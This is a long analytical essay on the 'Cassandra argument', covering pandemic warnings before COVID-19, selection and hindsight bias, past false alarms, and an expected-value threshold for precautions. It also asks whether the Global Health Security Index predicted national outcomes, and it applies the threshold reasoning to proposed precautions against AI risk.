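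The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. The task force found that many of the countries that responded fastest had experienced SARS or MERS, or had more infectious disease in normal times. But these countries differ from Britain in many other ways, and the task force also praised the early response of Norway and New Zealand, which had no comparable experience. It was also writing in the summer of 2020, and the pandemic would continue for years.

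The Cassandra argument needs examples of governments that acted on a warning and benefited. People usually cite South Korea, but it acted in response to an outbreak. Its success is much stronger evidence that preparation works than that governments can prepare on expert advice alone. Finland is a slightly better example, because it took a leading role in the Global Health Security Agenda and the task force counted it among the countries that had responded most effectively by the summer of 2020.

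### Why governments underpay for preparation

The estimated benefits of preparation far exceeded its cost. The monitoring board cited World Bank and WHO estimates that most countries could reach an acceptable level of readiness for $1 to $2 per person per year. It also cited an estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year on human and animal health systems would bring more than $30 billion in benefits. Some of these figures came from organisations that wanted governments to spend the money, so some scepticism is reasonable. But even the higher sum would pay for itself unless the benefits had been overestimated nearly ninefold.

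Governments spent much less. In 2019, foreign aid for pandemic preparedness in poorer countries came to $374 million, under 1% of all health aid. The monitoring board blamed a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during a scare and lose interest afterward. The Council on Foreign Relations task force thought this description was too generous, because preparedness aid had never risen above 1% of health aid, even after a scare. Both accounts can be true if governments respond to panic mostly by funding the fight against the current outbreak. Congress approved $5.4 billion during the Ebola epidemic, but by 2020 White House budget requests for pandemic preparedness abroad had fallen back to their pre-2014 level.

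Politicians' incentives explain much of this. Suppose a health minister spends £100 million on a testing network that prevents an epidemic eight years later. Nobody notices the epidemic that did not happen, so nobody thanks the minister, who has probably left office anyway. Meanwhile, opponents can point to the hospital the money could have built. A minister who sends doctors and money to the victims of a visible disaster gets credit at once. Hallett says, more gently, that politicians may be tempted to focus on the problem in front of them instead of an event that may never happen.

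Preparation also benefits people who do not pay for it. If Thailand stops an outbreak within its borders, Canada is safer too, so each country has a reason to let the others spend. In poor countries, money for disease surveillance may come out of the budget for schools or for diseases that are killing people now. The monitoring board expected most of these countries to spend their limited World Bank funds on other things.

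None of these obstacles comes from a lack of information. A minister who fully believes that a pandemic will come in the next 30 years still has little reason to pay for preparations this year.

### Preparedness since COVID-19

If governments had neglected pandemics mainly because they did not believe the experts, COVID-19 should have convinced them to prepare. By June 2023, the disease had been a factor in more than 225,000 deaths in Britain alone.

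Britain's influenza pandemic plan still dated from before COVID-19 when Hallett's report came out in July 2024, as Duncan Robertson pointed out in a comment republished by the scientists' group Independent SAGE. Officials had published the lessons of earlier simulations but had not put them into practice, he wrote, and he feared the same would happen to Hallett's recommendations. Hallett reported overwhelming expert evidence that another pandemic is likely in the near to medium future, and that it could be more contagious and more deadly.

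Her ten recommendations suggest that she, too, saw follow-through as a central problem. She wants a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. Each government would have to publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six, and report to its legislature on its readiness at least every three years. A new independent body would advise them all. These measures would make it harder for a government to commission a warning, accept it and then set it aside, as happened after Exercise Cygnus.

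She gave the four governments of the United Kingdom six months to respond, and they had all done so by 17 January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. These responses are a start, but Britain also responded formally to its exercises before 2020. The test will be how many of the recommendations it has carried out when the next pandemic comes. Britain is only one country, and rebuilding a national system takes time, but a lack of warning cannot explain the delay between 2020 and 2024.

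### What this does to the argument

Governments heard the warnings and acted on some of them, by founding CEPI and strengthening WHO, but did not act on others. The second step of the Cassandra argument, that governments largely failed to act on the warnings, therefore needs correcting. Much of what governments did build was for influenza, partly because their experts expected an influenza pandemic.

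The corrected version still supports a criticism of governments. They knew of specific gaps, such as the shortage of masks and the lack of an expandable testing system, and left them open although closing them would probably have cost little. Defenders of the argument can fairly call that a mistake by the standards of 2019.

But the correction weakens the advice to "listen to the experts". A British minister who decided in 2019 to follow official advice more closely would probably have ended up with a more thorough influenza plan. Britain needed someone to question that official advice, precautions that would work against more than one kind of virus, and a way to make sure the government did what it had agreed to do.

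## How much does one vindicated warning say about the next?

The Cassandra argument blames governments for the gaps they left open before 2020, and it also treats the fact that the pandemic warnings came true as a reason to act on warnings about AI. How strong a reason this is depends partly on why people chose the pandemic as their example.

### Why the choice of example matters

People cite the pandemic warnings because a pandemic followed. Judging warners by a case chosen because the warning came true is called selection on outcome. Suppose 1,000 people each try to predict ten coin tosses. On average, about one will get all ten right by luck. A reporter who interviewed only that person, without knowing about the other 999, might conclude that she has a gift.

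A fair test of a group of experts would start from a list of all the warnings they issued in some period, including the forgotten ones. Collections of famous warnings are rarely this complete. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a volume of case studies that were all about dangers the authorities had neglected. In the sequel, Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports that the editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary but received no suitable ones.

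Hansen and Tickner then looked for such examples themselves and found 88 cases in which someone had alleged that regulators overreacted. They judged only four to be genuine false alarms. In about a third of the 88, the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. They concluded that false alarms are rare compared with neglected dangers.

Four in 88 is the share of complaints about overreaction that held up, not the share of warnings that were wrong. Hansen and Tickner also counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. This excludes the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, since no regulator restricted the vaccine. Cambridge Network's *The perils of precaution* criticises the definition for letting so few cases qualify. The definition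 is reasonable for a study of overregulation, but an estimate of how often warnings come true must also count the false ones that governments ignored.

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts to argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that because extreme events are rare, forecasters who weigh all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a single signal predict them often and are occasionally right.

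This is a problem for a lone forecaster whose reputation rests on one surprising prediction that came true. It matters less for the pandemic warnings, because many expert bodies agreed on them and the main claims were not extreme. Influenza pandemics had occurred about once every 20 years, and the shortage of mask factories was already documented.

### How hindsight changes the picture of 2019

Selection on outcome affects which warnings people remember. People who know how something turned out also tend to believe it was more predictable than it was, and this hindsight bias affects how those warnings look to them.

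*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on hindsight. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one outcome as the true one. This outcome was different for each group, so three of the four were false.

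The students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened. In one version of the experiment, those who had read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave the Gurkhas a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who had read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind and found an increase in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

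In Fischhoff's second experiment, he told students the outcome but asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. The average increase was still 9.2 points. In the third, he asked students to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points. People who use the Cassandra argument do something similar, since they know about COVID-19 and are judging what ministers should have thought without that knowledge. Fischhoff's results suggest that trying to set that knowledge aside is not enough to remove its effect.

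Later attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful attempt from 2021 with 890 participants and failed ones from 2024 and 2025. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the effect with two standard methods. The bias is probably real, but COVID-19 may not have shifted people's judgments by the same ten points as the paragraph about Nepal did.

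Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A British minister in 2019 had warnings about Brexit as well as pandemics, and did not know which disaster would arrive first. The best protection against hindsight bias is to rely on what people wrote at the time. Those records support the criticism that governments neglected specific gaps, because officials had described many of the gaps before the pandemic, but they don't support the claim that anyone could have seen COVID-19 coming.

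### Health alarms that did not come true as feared

Health experts have also warned of pandemics that did not come. The most famous case began in January 1976, when soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 recruits. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher, was already worried. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, he recalls warning in The New York Times on 13 February of a possible imminent pandemic, the day he learned that samples from Fort Dix were on their way to his laboratory.

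The experts had reasons for concern. As Hansen and Tickner explain, many scientists believed that major influenza epidemics came every 11 years, which made the next one due in 1977, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford's advisers unanimously backed vaccinating the whole country, and Congress paid for it. The campaign vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks.

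The pandemic never came, but doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, among vaccinated people. By mid-December the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency running the campaign, knew of 107 cases and six deaths. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed the disorder, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

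David Sencer, who ran CDC at the time and lost his job over the affair, still defended the decision 30 years later. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but Hansen and Tickner, who have no such interest, also doubt that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew then. WHO's recommendation to wait and see looks wiser in hindsight, but Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes it to the limits on what WHO's member states could produce.

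In September 2005 David Nabarro, the United Nations' new coordinator for influenza, said that the next influenza pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. A bird flu called H5N1 was spreading through Asia, and scientists feared that it would start passing easily between humans. The Irish Times' *WHO dismisses claim flu pandemic could kill 150m* reported that WHO quickly distanced itself from the higher figure and estimated 2 million to 7.4 million deaths. According to Fox News, scientists' predictions ranged from under 2 million to 360 million.

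The next influenza pandemic, in 2009, was mild and came from a different strain, so even the low end of Nabarro's range was far too high. In his defence, The Independent reported that he gave the higher figure as what might happen if governments failed to act. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, told ABC News' *How Many People Could Bird Flu Kill?* (2005) that nobody could predict what an unseen virus would do. This is a good reason to give a wide range, but a wide range is also hard to prove wrong, since Nabarro would have seemed vindicated whether a pandemic killed 6 million people or 140 million.

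The third alarm concerned Ebola. In September 2014 CDC published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by its researchers Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. It projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported cases. The larger figure became famous, but according to CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014), it assumed no additional interventions and no change in how people behaved.

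The researchers also modelled what would happen if people acted. Charles River's *Sobering Ebola forecasts from the WHO, CDC* reports that the model showed the epidemic almost over by the end of January if about 70% of patients were isolated and safe burials were enforced by late December. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) reports that CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, said he did not expect the worst case.

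CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) later compared the projections with the reported cases up to 27 December. Liberia had 8,012 cases instead of about 226,000, so the projection was 28 times too high. Sierra Leone had 9,409, more than the projected 7,600. Part of the difference in Liberia probably came from foreign aid, which the forecast may have helped to bring, and from people changing how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. But Sierra Leone received aid too, and a forecast that assumes no aid should be too high when aid arrives. The forecast there was too low, so the model was also wrong about how fast the disease would spread.

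Ebola shows that a good warning can look like a false alarm when a government heeds it and prevents the disaster, so counting which warnings came true can be unfair to the people who gave them. These three cases also cannot show how often health experts are wrong, because they are famous for turning out differently from what experts warned, just as the warnings before COVID-19 are famous for coming true. They do show that a minister in 2019 who looked back at earlier alarms would have seen a mixed record.

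### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much selecting warnings by their outcome can matter. Suppose a group of experts is either reliable, with 60% of its warnings coming true, or unreliable, with only 10% coming true. Before looking at the group's record, an observer thinks the two are equally likely.

The observer picks one of the group's past warnings at random and finds that it came true. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the group is reliable is now

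(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%.

One success is strong evidence here because unreliable experts would seldom produce it.

Now suppose the group issued 20 separate warnings and the observer hears only that at least one came true. A reliable group would almost certainly get at least one right. An unreliable group would fail only if all 20 warnings were wrong, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The observer's probability that the group is reliable therefore rises only from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.88), or about 53%.

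The observer wants to know whether the group's next warning will come true. At the start, the probability is 35%, halfway between 60% and 10%. It rises to 53% if the observer learns that a warning picked at random came true, but only to 37% if the observer learns that at least one warning in 20 did.

A complete record would be far more useful than either piece of news. An observer who learned that exactly one of the 20 warnings had come true could be almost certain that the group was unreliable, since a reliable group would get about 12 right on average. People who cite a famous success rarely mention how many other warnings there were.

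Defenders of pandemic experts can fairly object that a severe pandemic was the main danger these experts had talked about for decades, rather than one of 20 unrelated warnings, so their success is closer to the 86% case. But someone using COVID-19 to support warnings about AI is choosing it from all the disasters that experts in any field have warned about, and such a large collection is almost certain to include a striking success.

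### When an unlikely disaster still justifies action

Defenders of the Cassandra argument have a better reply in its middle form, that a precaution, like insurance, can be worthwhile even if the disaster will probably not happen.

This can be made exact. Let L be the loss if the disaster happens, p the probability that it will happen, C the cost of a precaution, and e the share of the loss that the precaution would avert. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss falls by epL, but the government has to pay C. The precaution is worth buying when epL is greater than C, or equivalently when

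p > C / (eL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of disaster above which a precaution is worth its cost. If the loss is 100, and a precaution that costs 1 would avert a fifth of it, the threshold is 1 / (0.2 × 100), or 5%. If the probability of disaster is 5%, a government that acted on 20 such warnings would expect 19 false alarms and one disaster. It would spend 20 on precautions and save 20 in the disaster. Above 5%, it would expect to save more than it spent, even if most of the warnings were wrong.

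The threshold changes a great deal with the cost and effectiveness of the precaution. The table keeps the loss at 100.

| Cost of precaution (C) | Share of loss averted (e) | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% |
| 25 | 20% | Never worth buying |

The threshold can be low. In Chivers's figures for Britain, it was 1 in 6,000 a year if the precautions averted the whole loss, and it would be 1 in 1,200 if they averted only a fifth.

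Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) made a similar calculation for swine flu, published in the New England Journal of Medicine on 30 September, shortly before the vaccination campaign began. They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it, and considered the case where its probability was 10%. Vaccinating the target population would cost about $1 per person.

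On those figures, offering the vaccine to all 200 million Americans would cost about $200 million, while the expected loss without it was at least $600 million. The campaign would pay for itself if it averted a third of that loss, even though the epidemic would probably never come. Schoenbaum and colleagues found that it made more economic sense to vaccinate only adults aged 25 and over than to offer the vaccine to everyone, and that this narrower programme was justified if more than 59% of those adults accepted. By this reasoning, the absence of a pandemic does not prove that the campaign was a mistake.

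### Where this reply runs into trouble

The formula's result is only as accurate as its inputs. The input e is often the hardest to estimate, because COVID-19 provided little evidence about remedies that nobody had tried.

The probability may also be little better than a guess. In 1976 the experts did not tell the public how likely they thought a pandemic was. According to notes to *The Swine Flu Affair*, a history published by National Academies Press, some of them later gave their private estimates anonymously to Schoenbaum's study. Adam Oliver of the London School of Economics suggests that a government may give too much weight to the worst case when it does not know the probability of a catastrophe.

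This error becomes expensive when there are many warnings. Suppose a government receives 100, each with the loss of 100 and the 5% threshold from the example above. It does not know the probabilities, so it assumes 6% for each and buys all 100 precautions for a total of 100. If the true probability of each disaster is 1%, it should expect only one disaster and a saving of 20. It has spent five times that amount, although each decision looked sensible by itself.

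The track record of warnings therefore still matters. A low action threshold lets a government act on a warning that is less likely to be right, but the government still has to estimate how likely that is. A complete list of earlier warnings, including the failures, would help with that estimate, while a single famous success would not.

If a precaution also does harm H whether or not the disaster comes, the threshold rises to (C + H) / (eL). In the example with a 5% threshold, a harm of 4 would raise it to 25%. The swine flu vaccine caused little harm per person, and Sencer and Millar point out that its benefits would have far outweighed the risk if the virus had spread. But the virus did not spread, so the people who got Guillain-Barré syndrome from the vaccine were harmed for no benefit.

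Governments can sometimes avoid this by taking the harmless part of a precaution first. Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote the history of the affair, told WNYC Studios that the 1976 decision did not separate making the vaccine, which was a kind of insurance, from giving it to everyone. One member of CDC's advisory committee had proposed storing the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Sencer thought this would leave too little time to distribute it. His worry was reasonable, because the campaign later needed ten weeks to reach about a fifth of the population.

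Storing the vaccine would have lowered e, because some people would have caught influenza before their injection, but it would have avoided nearly all the harm if no pandemic came. Stoto (2002), in *The precautionary principle and emerging biological risks*, compared the swine flu campaign with the response to HIV in the blood supply in the early 1980s, and concluded that health officials tend to take full action or none. Under the formula, a partial precaution is often better, because each stage of a precaution has its own cost and threshold.

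### Which form of the argument survives

The weak form of the Cassandra argument, that a warning is not wrong just because people dismissed it, is sound. One example is enough to establish it, however that example was chosen.

The accuracy of the pandemic warnings does not show that warnings about AI are probably right, so the strong form of the argument fails. In the worked example, hearing about one selected success added only two percentage points to the probability that the next warning was right, even though that warning came from the same experts.

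The middle form of the argument still holds, but COVID-19 can help estimate at most one of the numbers in its threshold, the size of the loss. The others have to be estimated from evidence about AI and about each precaution.

The answer therefore differs between proposals. Suppose again that the disaster would cost 100. A small team of government analysts might cost 0.001 and avert 1% of the loss, so hiring them is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 0.1%. A halt to the training of new AI models might cost 10 and avert half the loss, which gives a threshold of 20%. With these numbers, which are also invented, someone who puts the probability at 3% can consistently support the analysts and oppose the halt.

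## Why did countries ranked best prepared do badly in COVID-19?

The first months of COVID-19 seemed to show that preparing for a pandemic prevents very little of the harm. In October 2019 a new ranking placed the United States first in the world for capacity to handle outbreaks, and Britain second. By mid-May 2020, both had reported more deaths per head than most other rich countries. Critics of the Cassandra argument can use this against its third step, that better preparation would have greatly reduced the harm. A precaution is worth its cost only if it prevents enough harm, so if the best-prepared countries did so badly, governments that neglected preparation may have lost little by it.

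### What the index measured

The ranking came from the Global Health Security Index, or GHS Index, which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to handle outbreaks. Its makers were the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers; the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which hosted the Event 201 exercise in the same month; and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. According to Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, a panel of 21 experts from 13 countries developed the framework. It has 34 indicators and 85 sub-indicators in six categories:

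- preventing dangerous pathogens from emerging or escaping;
- detecting and reporting outbreaks early;
- responding rapidly;
- treating the sick and protecting health workers;
- complying with international norms;
- the "risk environment", which covers political, social and economic conditions that make a country more vulnerable.

A country's overall score is a weighted average of the six. The researchers used only public information so they could apply the same rules to every country, including those that would never have let inspectors in. But this means a country can earn points for a published plan that would fail in practice, and gets none for a capacity that nobody has written up.

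The United States scored 83.5 on the 2019 GHS Index, followed by Britain (77.9), the Netherlands (75.6), Australia (75.5) and Canada (75.3). Equatorial Guinea came last with 16.2, and the average was 40.2. The index's main finding, that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic, agreed with the other warnings about readiness.

But every ranking puts some country first, even when the average score is low, and people remember first place more easily than the average. At a White House press conference on 26 February 2020, President Trump held up a chart of the ranking and pointed out that the United States was number one. In Britain, the index had encouraged similar confidence.

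GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19*, a statement from the early months of the pandemic, said that the top score did not mean the United States was adequately prepared, and listed the country's weak points. It ranked 175th of 195 for access to healthcare. It scored zero for public confidence in government, because fewer than 25% of Americans expressed any. Its weakest category, the health system, scored 73.8, which was still the best in the world and shows how low the general standard was. The index's makers had an interest in defending their work, but these marks came from the 2019 scores, so they did not invent the weaknesses after the fact.

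### The first comparisons

Researchers soon compared the scores with how countries had fared in the pandemic. Most calculated a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. If preparation saves lives, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths per head, making the correlation between scores and deaths negative.

Early in the pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have higher death rates. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports a correlation of 0.31 between GHS Index scores and deaths per million in the first half of 2020, and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, the voluntary outside assessment that WHO organises. The two measures agree closely, so a quirk of the GHS Index alone cannot explain the result.

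Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, lists six analyses from March to October 2020, all of which found that countries with higher scores tended to have worse outcomes. One covered the 167 countries with recorded deaths in August and found a correlation of 0.41 between score and deaths per million. Another, from October, found 0.35. These correlations are modest, and there were many exceptions. Even at 0.41, differences in score account for only about 17% of the variation in death rates (0.41 squared).

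Abbey and colleagues looked only at rich countries, which makes the comparison fairer. They ranked 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on four measures as of 15 May 2020: cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand people, and the share of cases that had recovered. They averaged the four ranks to get an overall ranking. New Zealand came first, Australia second and South Korea third. The United States came 32nd, Britain 35th and the Netherlands last. Countries that placed better in the GHS Index tended to place worse in this ranking, with a correlation of magnitude 0.41.

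Some of the data behind this result are very poor. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124%, which is impossible, and Britain's was 0.45%, which must mean that Britain recorded hardly any recoveries. Abbey and colleagues thought the recovery rate had limited use, but it makes up a quarter of their ranking. Counting cases also penalises countries that test more. Iceland had done the most testing per head in the group, and had the second-highest case rate. Deaths are the most reliable of the four measures, so the table uses only those.

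| Country | GHS Index rank | Score | Reported deaths per million by 15 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 260 |
| Britain | 2 | 77.9 | 495 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 75.6 | 326 |
| Australia | 4 | 75.5 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 75.3 | 145 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 4 |
| Slovakia | 52 | 47.9 | 5 |
| Iceland | 58 | 46.3 | 29 |

Three of the five countries ranked best prepared did badly. Australia and South Korea scored high and had very few deaths, but New Zealand and Slovakia had equally few with much lower scores. Nobody could have predicted from a country's 2019 score alone how it would do in the spring of 2020.

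*Should policy makers trust composite indices?* compares the index scores of 29 countries with their experience of the pandemic and notes that Brazil ranked 22nd, two places above Singapore. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that the index had failed most published tests.

### Why raw death counts mislead

Most of those tests used government-reported deaths per capita. An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the virus infects 30% of people in each of two countries, so both have controlled it equally well. People over 65 make up 20% of the population in the older country and 4% in the younger one. The virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of younger infected people.

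Deaths per million people are then

- older country: 1,000,000 × 0.30 × (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.001) = 3,240;
- younger country: 1,000,000 × 0.30 × (0.04 × 0.05 + 0.96 × 0.001) = 888.

The older country has more than three and a half times as many deaths per head, though its response was no worse. Now suppose that it records every death, while the younger country records only a third. The official figures are then 3,240 and 296 deaths per million, and the older country looks about 11 times worse. Even if the younger country let the virus infect 60% of its people, twice the share in the older country, it would report only 592 deaths per million.

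Countries differed widely in how completely they recorded COVID-19 deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. The average GHS Index score was 65.8 in the high-income group and 32.9 in sub-Saharan Africa. Laboratories that can identify a new virus raise both a country's score and its official death count. Rich countries also tend to have older populations. Fuller records and older populations both make high-scoring countries look worse in the raw figures, regardless of how well they fought the virus.

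Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues corrected for these problems one at a time, comparing countries of similar income in the period before vaccines. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more reported deaths, though the difference could be due to chance. When they replaced reported deaths with estimates of all COVID-19 deaths, they still found no clear link. After they also adjusted for age, a 10% higher score was associated with about 16% fewer deaths in the first 100 days and 10% fewer in the first 300. The 300-day result is borderline, since its margin of error just reaches zero. The stronger link at 100 days would make sense if preparation helped most at the start, before unprepared countries had time to improvise.

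Timing also distorts the early comparisons, because the virus did not reach every country at once. Goldschmidt followed 20 European countries, which had similar age structures and fairly reliable records. In July 2020 the correlation between preparedness scores and deaths per head was 0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. By the end of the year there was no correlation. The correlation was −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 by the end of that year, when higher scores were strongly associated with fewer deaths.

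The reversal happened because eastern Europe had escaped the first wave. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in Goldschmidt's group in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. Goldschmidt compares such countries to castles that look strong because nobody has seriously attacked them yet. Slovakia's death rate of five per million in May 2020 was a poor guide to how it would cope with a large outbreak.

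Vietnam went through something similar. It scored only 49.1, and several early studies cited it as proof that the index was wrong. Its daily cases stayed mostly in single digits until April 2021. The more contagious Delta variant then overwhelmed its defences, and by September it had more than 13,000 cases a day. A year of few infections is still an achievement, and it can save many lives if vaccines arrive in the meantime. But 2020 was too early to conclude from Vietnam's results that the index was worth little.

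Goldschmidt's result is only suggestive, because 20 countries is a small sample and he chose them himself. National wealth also predicted excess deaths slightly better than the index did, with a correlation of −0.71 against −0.69. His figures therefore cannot show whether countries such as Denmark and Finland benefited from preparing for pandemics or from being richer than Bulgaria and Romania.

### What happens when researchers correct the figures

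Three larger studies tried to make a fairer comparison, and they disagree.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covered 177 countries from January 2020 to the end of September 2021. It used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre that tries to correct official figures for missing cases and deaths. It looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of the infected died. Preventing infections depends mainly on public health measures, while saving the infected depends more on medical care, so a country could be good at one and bad at the other.

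They first adjusted for factors that governments could do little about in the short term. For infections, these included altitude, the seasons and national income. For deaths among the infected, they included age, obesity and smoking. Age alone explained about 47% of the variation between countries in the share of infected people who died. They then compared the remaining differences between countries with the GHS Index, the Joint External Evaluation and measures of healthcare capacity, and found no meaningful link between the preparedness scores and either outcome.

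Trust predicted infection rates better than preparedness rankings did. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that, if trust caused these differences, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13% of infections worldwide, and raising trust between people to that country's level would have prevented about 40%. These estimates depend heavily on that assumption. Trust between people is lower where incomes are more unequal and officials more corrupt, so the 40% may partly reflect those conditions. Still, trust could plausibly reduce infections by encouraging vaccination, since the researchers also found that more people got vaccinated in middle- and high-income countries with higher trust.

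Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the index. They used IHME's estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries up to the end of 2021. For each country they worked out how many people would have died if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. They then divided the country's excess deaths by that number:

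comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected from the country's age structure.

If the older country in the invented example above is the standard, both countries have a ratio of 1, as they should, because they controlled the virus equally well. Using the younger country's official death count instead of its true deaths would lower its ratio to one third, so the method needs good estimates of excess deaths as well as a correction for age.

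The correlation between index scores and excess deaths per head was 0.11, close to zero, before the age correction and −0.39 after it. Among countries of similar income, each extra five points on the index was associated with an age-corrected mortality ratio 0.21 lower. A ten-point gap, about the difference between Australia and Spain, would therefore be associated with a ratio 0.42 lower, a drop of almost a quarter from the world average of 1.79.

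The evidence for this link has two weaknesses. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues tested 57 measures, so they set a strict standard to avoid mistaking chance for a pattern. After adjustment for income, the overall score narrowly missed that standard. This weakness is minor, because the overall score was the main measure they wanted to test. The more serious weakness is that the link disappeared when they used excess death estimates from WHO or The Economist instead of IHME's.

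The researchers also had a stake in the result. Three of them worked at NTI, which publishes the index, and two at the Gates Foundation, which has long argued for spending on pandemic preparedness. They declared no competing interests. But they published the unfavourable results they got with the WHO and Economist data as well as the favourable ones. The Gates Foundation also helped to fund Bollyky and colleagues, who found no link between scores and outcomes, so its involvement does not guarantee a favourable result.

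Both teams relied on IHME, so their disagreement is surprising. It may have arisen because Bollyky and colleagues analyzed infections separately from deaths among the infected. If preparation slightly reduced both, each effect might be too small to detect by itself but visible in total deaths. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for more background differences, which could be another reason.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of missing deaths by including only the 59 countries with complete monthly records from 2015 to 2024. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. After that, the link mostly disappeared as excess deaths fell everywhere.

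Jang and colleagues then separated advanced economies from emerging ones. The link weakened within each group, and in most years it was no longer distinguishable from chance. Advanced economies had higher scores, averaging 57.9 against 47.4, and fewer excess deaths in the first two years, so much of the overall pattern came from comparing richer countries with poorer ones. They concluded that the index mostly reflects a country's general strength, such as its wealth and the quality of its institutions.

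That conclusion may go too far, because splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves fewer in each and makes a real effect harder to detect. In their 2024 study, Ledesma and colleagues divided countries into four income groups, and in all four, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths after correction for age and under-reporting. None of the four results would be convincing alone, but their agreement is some evidence for the index.

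### Why the United States still did badly

The United States still did badly after the corrections. Among the 57 high-income countries in the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, 40 had a lower mortality ratio than the United States. Age, record-keeping and timing can explain why rich countries as a group looked worse than poor ones in 2020, but most of those 40 countries were also rich, with old populations and reliable death records.

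One explanation, which the GHS Index statement gave early in the pandemic, is that the United States had the means to respond but did not use them well. Testing is the clearest example. In 2019 the United States had the highest score in the world for early detection, 98.2, compared with 92.1 for South Korea. But official rules then prevented laboratories from rolling out tests quickly, according to Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues. By the middle of May 2020, according to Abbey and colleagues, the United States had carried out more than twice as many tests per head as South Korea, but it had also reported about 50 times as many deaths per head. New Zealand contained the virus despite scoring only 36.7 for early detection.

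Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues also blame mixed messages to the public and the states' separate strategies. Goldschmidt notes that even after adjusting for age, the worst-hit American state had 5.4 times the death rate of the least affected. All fifty states share one national score, so the index could not have predicted any of that difference. The index's makers acknowledged that they had not looked at how individual states tested people and reported the results.

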